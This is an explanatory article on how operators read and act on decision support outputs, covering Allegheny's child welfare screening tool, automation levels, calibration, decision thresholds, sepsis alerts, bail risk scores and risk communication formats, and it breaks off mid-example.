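# How people interpret and act on the outputs of decision support systems

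## What is a decision support system, and what does its operator do?

A decision support system is software that produces an output to inform a decision which a person formally makes. The output may be a number, a warning, a ranked list or a paragraph of advice. The operator is the person who receives the output and makes the decision, such as a judge setting bail, a nurse on a ward, a caseworker in a welfare office or an officer choosing military targets.

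The term "decision support system" comes from management research of the 1970s. Scott Morton (1978) called the title of his own *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems* something of a misnomer and thought "decision support" would have been the better phrase, because using a computer to support a decision is different from using it to make one. American medical regulation draws much the same distinction. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on the subject is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition for this exclusion, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. Software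 for time-critical decisions is still regulated as a device, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

### One case, from the phone call to the decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes how it works.

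When someone calls the county's hotline with a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator ("screening in") or close the matter ("screening out"). The county must investigate all child protective services referrals. Screeners have discretion over the other type, general protective services referrals, which cover such things as neglect, truancy and parents' substance use, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). These made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

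The screener checks the report with the caller and against official records, and adds the other relevant people in the household. The county's data warehouse supplies public agencies' records on these people, such as earlier child welfare contacts, criminal history and behavioural health. Screeners may read these records themselves, but they run to hundreds of items, and the intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day.

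The model's builders used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with some 800 data features available at the time of screening, to work out which features best predicted what later happened to the child. The current version estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, and the software converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20. In the version that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, each step stood for a twentieth of the ranked cases, so a score of 20 meant that a case was in the riskiest twentieth, not that it had an estimated probability of 20%.

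A referral often involves several children, but the screener sees only one score. The first version of the tool ran two models for each child, one predicting removal from the home ("placement") and one predicting another referral, and displayed the highest score from any child and either model. In an example from the department's methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. That score comes from the re-referral model, which the county later dropped because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

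The screener's display depends on the score and the children's ages. Under the rules the county described in 2024, if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the application shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and preselects "screen in". If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, it shows "low-risk protocol" and preselects "screen out". Otherwise the screener sees the number. In the tool's early years, the number appeared on a picture of a thermometer. The county's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) reports that most screeners who had an opinion of the thermometer found it of limited or no help.

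People can change the result at several points along this path, some of them before a score exists. The screener decides who belongs to the household and who is accused in the report, and the model's inputs depend on both. Some screeners have rerun the tool with slightly different data to learn how it calculates scores. Before any of this, county managers chose which outcome to predict and set the cut-offs at 12 and 18.

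After the score appears, the screener considers it alongside what the caller said. A supervisor can override the preselected answer, and supervisors regularly do. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff accepted the preselected answer for 61% of the referrals that the tool had marked to be screened in.

Once the county decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so the department concludes that it does not affect decisions to open a case or remove a child. The score has no direct influence on these decisions, but it still influences them indirectly, because an investigator can only assess a family that a screener has sent on.

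### Forms of output

The 1 to 20 number is a score, which estimates how likely an outcome is or ranks cases by that likelihood. A screener who sees a 14 gets information about risk but no instruction about what to do.

"High-risk protocol" is a label. Labels sort cases into named groups, usually by applying a cutoff to a score, which discards detail. The screener cannot see the score, so they cannot tell an 18 from a 20.

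An alert interrupts the operator's work. A common example is the warning in hospital prescribing software that two drugs interact. The CITI Program, a provider of research training, lists this function in its overview of the FDA guidance. Seeing no warning can also affect prescribers, who may assume that the software checked and found nothing.

A ranking orders cases for people who cannot look at all of them with equal care. New York City's child welfare agency argues that its algorithms need no public oversight because they prioritise cases for employees to review and do not make final decisions, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, an article sharply critical of the agency. This argument is weak if staff time is short, because the ranking then determines who gets attention first.

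A recommendation is a suggested action. In hospital software, it can take the form of an order set, which is a group of tests and treatments that follows a clinical guideline. A doctor can sign the order set as it is or edit it.

Written advice has become common with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A doctor who describes a patient to a chatbot and asks what to do next gets paragraphs that may mix facts, a prediction and a recommendation. Software that summarises a patient's record doesn't propose anything, but it does select what the doctor will read.

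Real systems mix these forms, and the wording can make them hard to tell apart. Allegheny used to label its highest scores "mandatory screen-in". The label reads like an order, but it was a default, because the screener could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

### Stages and levels of automation

Some machines only gather information, and others act on it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and most later scales are based on it. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised it in 2000 because a single level poorly describes a machine that does much of one part of a job and none of another. They divided the job into four stages and gave each its own level.

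On a hospital ward, a monitor acquires information by recording a patient's heart rate and temperature. A program analyses the readings by combining them into an estimate of the patient's risk of infection. If the program also proposes an antibiotic, it helps select a decision, and a pump that delivers the drug carries out that decision. A hospital could automate any of these steps and leave the others to the nurse.

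For the selection of decisions and the actions that follow, the ten levels run roughly like this:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
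9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the human hears of it.
10. It acts and takes no account of the human.

The important change for an operator comes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator does nothing, the machine waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, so a person who is too distracted or overloaded to respond holds up only the level 5 system. Decision support in the ordinary sense stops at about level 5.

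Three systems illustrate the range. The third, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on American F-16 fighters, takes over the controls when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The level numbers are approximate.

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Reads the new prescription and the patient's other drugs | Looks for a dangerous pair | Warns against one option and may name no substitute (below level 4) | The prescriber |
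| Allegheny tool, high-risk protocol | Pulls county records on the household | Computes the score | Preselects "screen in" (level 4) | The screener and supervisor |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Tracks position, speed and terrain | Predicts the flight path | Picks the recovery manoeuvre | Flies it unless the pilot overrides (level 6) |

The Allegheny tool and the fighter's system both automate the first two stages almost completely. They differ in the third and fourth stages, where the screener has time to read a file but the pilot has only a second or two.

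Newer scales for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, are based on the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) names five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" here means only a user who directs the work while the agent helps on demand. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, and an observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scheme to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes it in a compendium of criteria. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" in the approver's role, where a person who approves everything has the same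 effect as an observer.

A known weakness of such schemes is that a person's role on paper can differ from what the person does. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, agree with their colleague David Kaber that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the mismatch between prediction and observation is frustrating. They think the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information.

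### Two ways of studying operators

Human factors research developed around cockpits and control rooms. It treats the operator as someone with limited attention, a workload and a rate of error. Most of its studies are experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports one in which thirty subjects performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with several automation failures. Automation improved performance most in normal operation when the machine carried out the actions, but subjects then recovered less well from failures because they had stopped performing the task themselves. Performance was worse when human and machine generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and improved situation awareness but barely improved performance.

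Researchers need an experiment to learn this, because watching an office would not let them measure what happens when a machine fails or repeat the same task at different levels. But the thirty subjects had no supervisor to persuade, no backlog, and no family on the phone.

Sociotechnical research studies the rules, roles and institutions around a tool, usually through observation, interviews and documents. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of a child welfare agency, criticises most studies of people working with AI for being isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing sites, when organisational pressure, limited time and scarce resources shape caseworkers' decisions. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas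 County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on the past and lacked context.

Transcripts like these show the reasons people give one another, which an experiment on someone working alone would miss. They are poor at showing what would have happened without the score, because that requires a comparison group. An earlier randomised trial in Colorado, by three of the same four researchers, had one. According to Allegheny County's research summary, the trial found a saving of about 5% in processing time per referral, a difference so small that the caseworkers could hardly have reported it themselves.

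### Basic terms

Both traditions share a vocabulary, though not every author uses it consistently.

- Reliance is the extent to which an output changes what the operator decides.
- Trust is an attitude, a willingness to leave a judgement to the system without full knowledge of how it works.
- An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.
- Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence.
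- Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err.

An operator over-relies on a system by accepting its wrong outputs and under-relies on it by rejecting its correct ones. Automation bias produces commission errors, in which the operator acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which the operator fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

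Many studies measure reliance and call it trust, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that reliance is a poor measure of trust in child welfare screening. The risk score covers only one consideration, and a screener also has to weigh what the caller said, how recently someone investigated the family and what resources the county has. A screener can therefore believe that a score of 18 is a good estimate of the risk and still close the case.

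## Why does a score not settle the decision?

A screener can trust a high score and still close the case without contradicting herself, because her decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, whether an investigation would help, and any information she has that the model didn't use. The score may also be unsound.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Among patients it gives a 10% risk of having a disease, about 10 in 100 should have it.

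Developers more often report discrimination, which is how well a model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would appear to have a risk below 1%.

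Smaller errors than that change who gets treated. Two British models estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and a test on 2 million patients found almost the same AUC for both, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports that, with the traditional cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206. A doctor using NICE Framingham would see only "20%" on the screen and could not tell that the true risk was lower.

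Good calibration in one place doesn't guarantee it in another. A model built in a university hospital, where the disease is common, may overestimate risk in a regional hospital where it is rarer. Patients and treatments also change over time. A model that is too complex for the amount of training data fits random noise, which typically makes its high risk estimates too high and its low ones too low. Yet evaluations of machine learning models in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery.

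Even a calibrated score describes a group. A score of 10% means that about one in ten patients with that score has the disease, but it doesn't show which ones. The group may also include patients whose risk is 5% and patients whose risk is 15%, whom the model cannot tell apart. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call it "utopic" to expect correct risks for every combination of patient characteristics.

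### The decision threshold

Suppose that the probability is sound and a doctor has to treat or not treat. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has it, compared with leaving that patient untreated, and H the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. Treatment then brings B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice when

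p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms with p to one side gives

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which depends only on the ratio of B to H. If the benefit is as large as the harm, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 50%. If the benefit is nine times as large, the threshold is 10%.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975, according to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of ordering a further test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and in between, test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

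Thresholds therefore vary with the disease and the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

People who face the same choice can also set different thresholds for acting. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend extensive surgery above a 10% risk of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. But when clinicians from several countries discussed the threshold, their answers ranged from 5%, or up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40%, or up to one and a half. These clinicians could all accept that a patient's risk is 20% and still disagree about whether to perform the surgery, and better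 statistics would not resolve that disagreement.

Developers sometimes try to avoid judging harm by choosing the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the model does not flag). Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. A developer who chooses the cut-off this way has still made a judgement about harm, but without noticing it.

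The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges deciding on bail, separates the estimate of risk from the judgement about how to respond. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that the scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction turns them into a recommendation using its own framework, which reflects local circumstances and values. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations if they were arrested in different counties.

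Doctors seem to behave roughly as the formula implies. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, 39 of them practising physicians, written cases of a blood clot in the lung and of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit of treatment shrank relative to the harm. A model that added intuition and regret predicted their choices better than the formula alone. But the cases stated the benefits and harms, and the first case in each set also stated the threshold, so the result may not apply on a ward where nobody supplies these figures.

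### A worked example: one alert, two wards

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 patients with an alert, 16 have sepsis, so the alert's positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged patient has the condition, is about 14%. This is much lower than 80% or 90% because healthy patients outnumber septic ones by 49 to 1, and the alert flags 98 of the 980 healthy patients but only 16 of the 20 septic ones. If the same alert ran in an intensive care unit where 100 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, it would flag 80 of them and 90 others. Its predictive value would rise to 47% because the base rate, the share of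 patients who have the condition, is higher there.

Suppose that "acting" means starting antibiotics at once. On the first ward, the benefit of treating a septic patient is nine times the harm of treating one without sepsis, so the threshold is 10% and staff should act on the alert. On the second ward, perhaps because its patients tolerate the drugs badly, the benefit is only four times the harm, so the threshold is 20% and staff should not treat on the alert alone. If we count each needless treatment as one unit of harm, acting on every alert produces a net gain of 16 × 9 − 98 = 46 units on the first ward and a net loss of 98 − 16 × 4 = 34 units on the second.

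The second ward can still use the alert. A blood test does much less harm than a course of antibiotics, so a 14% risk may well justify the test.

These invented figures are close to real ones. Epic, an electronic records company, sells a model that predicts sepsis. In a validation cited by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the first version missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a positive predictive value of 12% for that version. The second version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. It also reports a predictive value that is still low, a heavy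 load of alerts and large differences between institutions.

The predictive value also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or alerts, because the model recalculates its score throughout a patient's stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of the hospital stays flagged by the second version involved sepsis, but that only about 4% of its individual alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A ward with a treatment threshold of 10% would treat based on the per-stay figure but not the per-alert figure. The per-alert figure is closer to the situation of a nurse who has to respond to each alert as it arrives.

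### What the record counts as the outcome

A model can only learn to predict outcomes that someone recorded. In the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues analyse, "new criminal activity" means that police arrested or cited the defendant for an offence that can carry jail time. Police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who haven't committed one. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have higher scores even if they offend at the same rate. A model that is perfectly calibrated for arrest can therefore be badly wrong about crime, and a calibration check won't reveal this because it uses the same arrest records.

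Hospitals and insurers have had a similar problem with programmes that give extra care to the sickest patients. Widely used tools select patients by predicting the cost of their care, as a proxy for how ill they are. But patients who can't get to a doctor cost little, however ill they are. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same score on one such tool. Liu and colleagues argue that naivety doesn't explain the choice of cost, since hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers and so have cost data available.

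Even a diagnosis depends on a choice of definition. Doctors have defined sepsis in several ways, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained the second version of its model on one of them, Sepsis-3. A doctor with a different definition in mind will read the score as the probability of a slightly different condition from the one the model predicts.

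A proxy can still be useful. Allegheny's tool predicts removal from the home, which at least tends to follow serious danger to a child. But the operator has to judge how much the recorded event differs from the one that matters in the case at hand, and the score doesn't help with that judgment.

### High risk and the effect of acting

Liu and colleagues use two examples to separate decisions for which a prediction is enough from those that need an estimate of the intervention's effect. In the first, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella works for everyone and has no effect on the weather. In the second, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how much better the patient will do with it than without it, and she can't learn that from a prediction of how ill the patient will become.

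Most risk scores are of the umbrella kind, and institutions use many of them for decisions of the other kind. Imai and colleagues show what goes missing in the case of bail. They sort defendants by what would happen under each of two decisions, release without bail and cash bail:

- A "safe" defendant would not be rearrested under either.
- A "preventable" one would be rearrested only if released without bail.
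- A "backlash" one would be rearrested only if the judge imposed bail.
- A "hopeless" one would be rearrested under both.

A conventional score estimates the chance of rearrest after release, so it doesn't distinguish defendants whose rearrest bail would prevent from those who would be rearrested either way. It also doesn't distinguish defendants who wouldn't be rearrested either way from those who would be rearrested only if bail were set. For example, every defendant in two groups of 100 could have the same score, a 30% risk of rearrest. If bail would prevent all 30 expected rearrests in the first group and none in the second, the case for bail would be much stronger in the first.

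Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that estimate how likely a person is to belong to each of the four types, so that a court can attach a different value to each type. They describe the framework but do not build a score for any court. These probabilities are hard to estimate because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. Once a judge imposes bail, researchers can only infer what the defendant would have done without it. That requires either a randomised trial or the assumption that they have recorded everything that influenced the judge.

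The threshold also depends on the treatment's effect. Pauker and Kassirer's formula concerns a disease that the patient may already have. When a score predicts an event that treatment is meant to prevent, everyone treated bears the risks and only some people benefit. If the treatment prevents a fraction R of the events and causes harm H, measured on the same scale as the event, it is worthwhile when p × R > H, or p > H / R, where p is the probability of the event without treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues apply this to patients who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to stay on the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. In a trial, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of about 81%, and Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. The threshold is therefore 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%, and a patient with the average risk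 of 7.1% should continue. If the drug were half as effective, the threshold would double to nearly 12%, and the same patient with the same risk score should stop.

A person's risk is sometimes only weakly related to how much an intervention would help them. An American programme scored people claiming unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need it, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. In the study that Liu and colleagues describe, the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, a decision matrix recommended supervised release for defendants above a certain risk. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more among riskier defendants, but that its effect also differed by race, so selecting by risk didn't select the people it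 would help most. They present this analysis as exploratory and not sufficient for a policy recommendation.

There are still decent arguments for giving help to the people at highest risk. A city may think it owes its scarce housing to the people in the worst position, even if others would gain more from it. Effects are also much harder to estimate than risks. And if an intervention helps nearly everyone who would otherwise come to harm, as a large cash grant might for people about to lose their homes, the problem is close to the umbrella case and a good prediction is enough. An institution that allocates help by risk should be able to say which of these reasons it relies on.

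Past interventions can also make scores misleading, because the data include their effects. If a hospital has always treated certain patients promptly, its records will show them doing well, and a model trained on those records may rate them as low-risk. A doctor who withheld treatment because of that rating would remove the cause of the good results. Conversely, a model trained before a county introduced services that reduce rearrests will overestimate the risk of defendants who now receive them. Liu and colleagues repeat the term "zombie predictions" for these estimates.

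### Equally accurate models, different scores

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 100 patients and each classifies 90 correctly. If they make their mistakes on different patients, they disagree about 20 of the 100, and their accuracy gives the hospital no reason to prefer either. Disagreement between models that are about equally accurate is called predictive multiplicity. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). Ambiguity is the share of people whose classification would change under at least one model about as accurate as the chosen one. Discrepancy is the largest share whose classification would change if the developer switched to just one of those models.

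Two well-calibrated models can give the same person different risks. A 70-year-old woman with kidney disease might get a risk of 8% from a model that relies mostly on age, because 8% of people her age have the outcome. A model that relies mostly on kidney function might give her 15%, because that is the rate among people with kidneys like hers. Both numbers match the records. If the threshold for treatment is 10%, she gets treated under the second model but not the first, because of which variables a developer chose to use.

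This may hardly matter to the hospital as a whole, since either model would lead to about the same number of mistakes, but it matters to the woman and to anyone who has to justify the decision to her. An operator who knew that equally good models disagreed about a patient would have reason to treat the score as weak evidence and look harder at the rest of the file. Most systems show only one model's output, so the operator doesn't learn about the disagreement.

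### What the operator knows

The Public Safety Assessment uses nine inputs: the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. Judges in the Utah trial also had the charges, any criminal records they chose to search for, and a sworn statement, almost always by the arresting officer, that described the arrest in a paragraph or two. The score used nothing from the officer's account, where a judge might read that the defendant had threatened to come back or that the incident was just an argument over a parking space.

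Such a fact should change the estimate, and there is a rule for how much. In the sepsis alert example, 16 flagged patients have sepsis for every 98 who don't. Suppose a nurse notices that a flagged patient has become confused, a sign three times as common in patients with sepsis as in the others. The odds triple from 16:98 to 48:98, and the probability rises from 14% to 33%. Now even the ward with the 20% threshold should treat.

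This works only if the sign isn't already one of the model's inputs. If confusion was an input, the nurse has counted the same evidence twice and 33% is too high. An operator therefore needs to know what went into a score before she adds to it, and often she doesn't know. Extra information can also be slanted. The Utah judges decided on paper, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or a lawyer. They had more information than the model, but much of it came from the arresting officer. Whether operators use such information well enough to improve on the output is an empirical question.

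### The case for binding rules

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known case against human discretion in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, on matters such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Later reviews of many more studies have reached much the same conclusion.

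Meehl knew that formulas can miss relevant facts. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are rare and easy to recognise, while most of the reasons people give for making an exception are neither. If an official may depart from the score whenever a case seems special, the score's influence on her decisions depends on how often cases seem special to her.

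A formula's great advantage over people is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts. A doctor may give a symptom more weight in the morning than at the end of a night shift, and two judges with the same file may set different bail. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses that individual clinicians had made from a personality test. Each formula used only the clinician's own way of weighing the evidence, yet it usually matched the true diagnosis slightly better than the clinician had, because it applied those weights consistently.

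Consistency has value apart from accuracy. A defendant can look up a published rule, see how it applies to him and point out a mistake in the inputs, which is much harder with a judge's overall impression. A rule also protects people from an official who is lenient with those who remind her of herself. But a rule applies its mistakes consistently too. If a hundred screeners use a bad proxy at their discretion, some will notice and compensate, whereas a binding cut-off applies the error to every family.

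Meehl's evidence supports rules for the part of a decision that is a prediction. It would justify a hospital in telling its doctors not to change the model's 7% estimate unless they can name a fact the model lacks. It gives the hospital no reason to set one threshold for everyone, because patients weigh the harms differently. For patients on rivaroxaban, the harms are bleeds and clots. On average, people regard a serious bleed as about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold for continuing the drug from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some regard the two as equally bad, which leaves their threshold at 5.9%, and others would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers theirs to 0.3%. A patient with a 3% risk should stop the drug if she is in the first of these two groups and continue it if she is in the second, and her doctor can only find out which by asking her.

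## What do operators take a number, label or recommendation to mean?

Before asking that patient what she would accept, the doctor has to tell her the risk. The doctor could fairly describe it as "3%", "30 in 1,000", "low" or "less than half the average", but people respond to these descriptions differently. Operators are in the patient's position whenever they read a screen, because someone else has chosen how to present the estimate.

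### Percentages, counts and ranks

People draw different conclusions from a probability of .20 and from "2 out of 10", according to Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders*. Most people also consider a risk of 1,286 out of 10,000 worse than one of 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as high. They seem to react to the 1,286 and pay too little attention to the 10,000. An operator who sees one case's risk per 100 and another's per 10,000 may therefore misjudge which case has the higher risk.

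Readers can mistake a rank for a probability. An expert might describe an offender as being in the "top 19%" for risk, and a hurried reader could take this to mean an 81% chance of another crime.

How far a rank can be from a probability depends on the base rate. Suppose a score from 1 to 10 sorts people into tenths, and the outcome happens to 3% of them. Out of 1,000 people, 30 will have the outcome, and the top tenth contains 100 people. Even if a perfect model put all 30 in the top tenth, only 30% of that group would have the outcome. The average risk in the top tenth can't exceed ten times the base rate, so an operator who reads "10 out of 10" as near certainty is badly wrong about any rare outcome. When the outcome is common, an operator can instead underestimate the risk of someone with a low score. If 60% of people leaving a prison are rearrested, someone in the lowest tenth might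 still have a 30% risk.

The absolute risk implied by a risk ratio also depends on the base rate. "2.3 times as likely as the typical offender" means a risk of 46% if the typical offender's risk is 20%, and 2.3% if it is 1%.

### Labels

Many professionals prefer words to numbers. Harris, Tran and colleagues found that ear, nose and throat surgeons liked to describe risks with phrases such as "high risk", but varied considerably in the phrases they used (*An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist*, 2022).

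Readers also vary in their interpretations, which can be far from what the writer meant. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read that a side effect was "very common" estimated its probability at 75% on average, while those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" estimated 54%. The number helped a lot, but the average estimate was still 14 points above it. Without a group that saw the number alone, it's hard to know whether the words "very common" kept the estimate high.

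Most American states allow courts to commit people to a mental hospital against their will if they have a mental disorder and are "dangerous". *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (Slovic and Monahan, 1994) examined what probability people attach to this label. Its participants, 191 young adults who were mostly students, read 32 short descriptions of psychiatric patients, which varied eight facts such as past assaults, anger and delusions. For each patient, they estimated the chance that the patient would harm someone within three years, then said whether the patient was dangerous and whether to use coercion if the patient refused to enter hospital.

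Half the participants gave their estimates on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Most of them behaved as if they had a cut-off, calling almost nobody below it dangerous and almost everybody above it dangerous. But the cut-offs ranged from 30% to 90%, with a median of 60%. If one participant calls a patient dangerous and another calls a second patient not dangerous, the second patient may well have the higher estimated risk.

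The other half used a scale with more options at the low end, including 1 in 1,000, 1% and 2%, and a top option of "greater than 40%". Their average estimate for the same patients was 12%, compared with 44% in the first group. Yet the two groups ranked the patients almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95, and the share of patients they called dangerous differed much less, at 31% and 37%. The median cut-off fell from 60% to 20%, which in both cases was about 60% of the way up the scale. The participants seem to have had a stable sense of which patients were more dangerous, but the probabilities they gave changed with the scale. Slovic and Monahan report replicating these findings in a second study with forensic clinicians.

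If people will say 12% or 44% about the same patient depending on the options they are shown, an operator who receives a calibrated score of 12% may have no settled idea of whether that is high.

A label settles that question for the reader, which may be why labels have more influence than numbers. Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, ran a simulated hearing on whether to commit a man as a sexually violent predator. An expert told mock jurors that he was at one of four risk levels on the Static-99R, a scale that estimates the chance of another sexual offence, and expressed the level in either words or numbers. The jurors committed him more often at higher risk levels only when the expert used words. They didn't distinguish well among the four levels and seemed to sort them into "low" and "high". They also overestimated the risk of reoffending,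 especially when the expert used a label for a higher risk.

An earlier experiment with the same scale also found that laypeople are more receptive to an interpretive label than to statistics, according to Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*. Both formats have drawbacks. Jurors who heard numbers didn't act on differences in risk that should have mattered, while jurors who heard labels did act on them but overestimated the risk.

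### Colours and recommendations

Colour can work as a label even when the designer only meant it to make a chart easier to read. Liu and colleagues note that the decision matrix for the Public Safety Assessment, the bail score, once marked the higher-risk groups in red, even though defendants with high scores had a low absolute risk overall. A later version uses shades of green. Both versions correctly show which groups are riskier, but a judge who sees red may reasonably think that someone has found the risk unacceptable. Measuring how much the red affected judges would require comparing similar cases under each version.

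A recommendation is a poor guide to risk because counties turn the same bail scores into different recommendations. A judge who takes the recommendation as evidence of danger, and then adds her own caution, mistakes the county's caution for a fact about the defendant. She may also follow the recommendation to protect herself from blame, regardless of what she thinks the risk is.

### Three numbers that look alike

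An operator who sees a percentage has to know what it is a percentage of. It may be an estimate of risk, the system's confidence in its own classification, or a measure of the system's overall performance. For example, the bail tool that Green and Chen built for *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020) estimated the chance that a defendant, if released, would miss the court date or be arrested before trial. Suppose it gives a defendant a risk of 30%, and a designer adds a yes-or-no classification with a cutoff of 50%.

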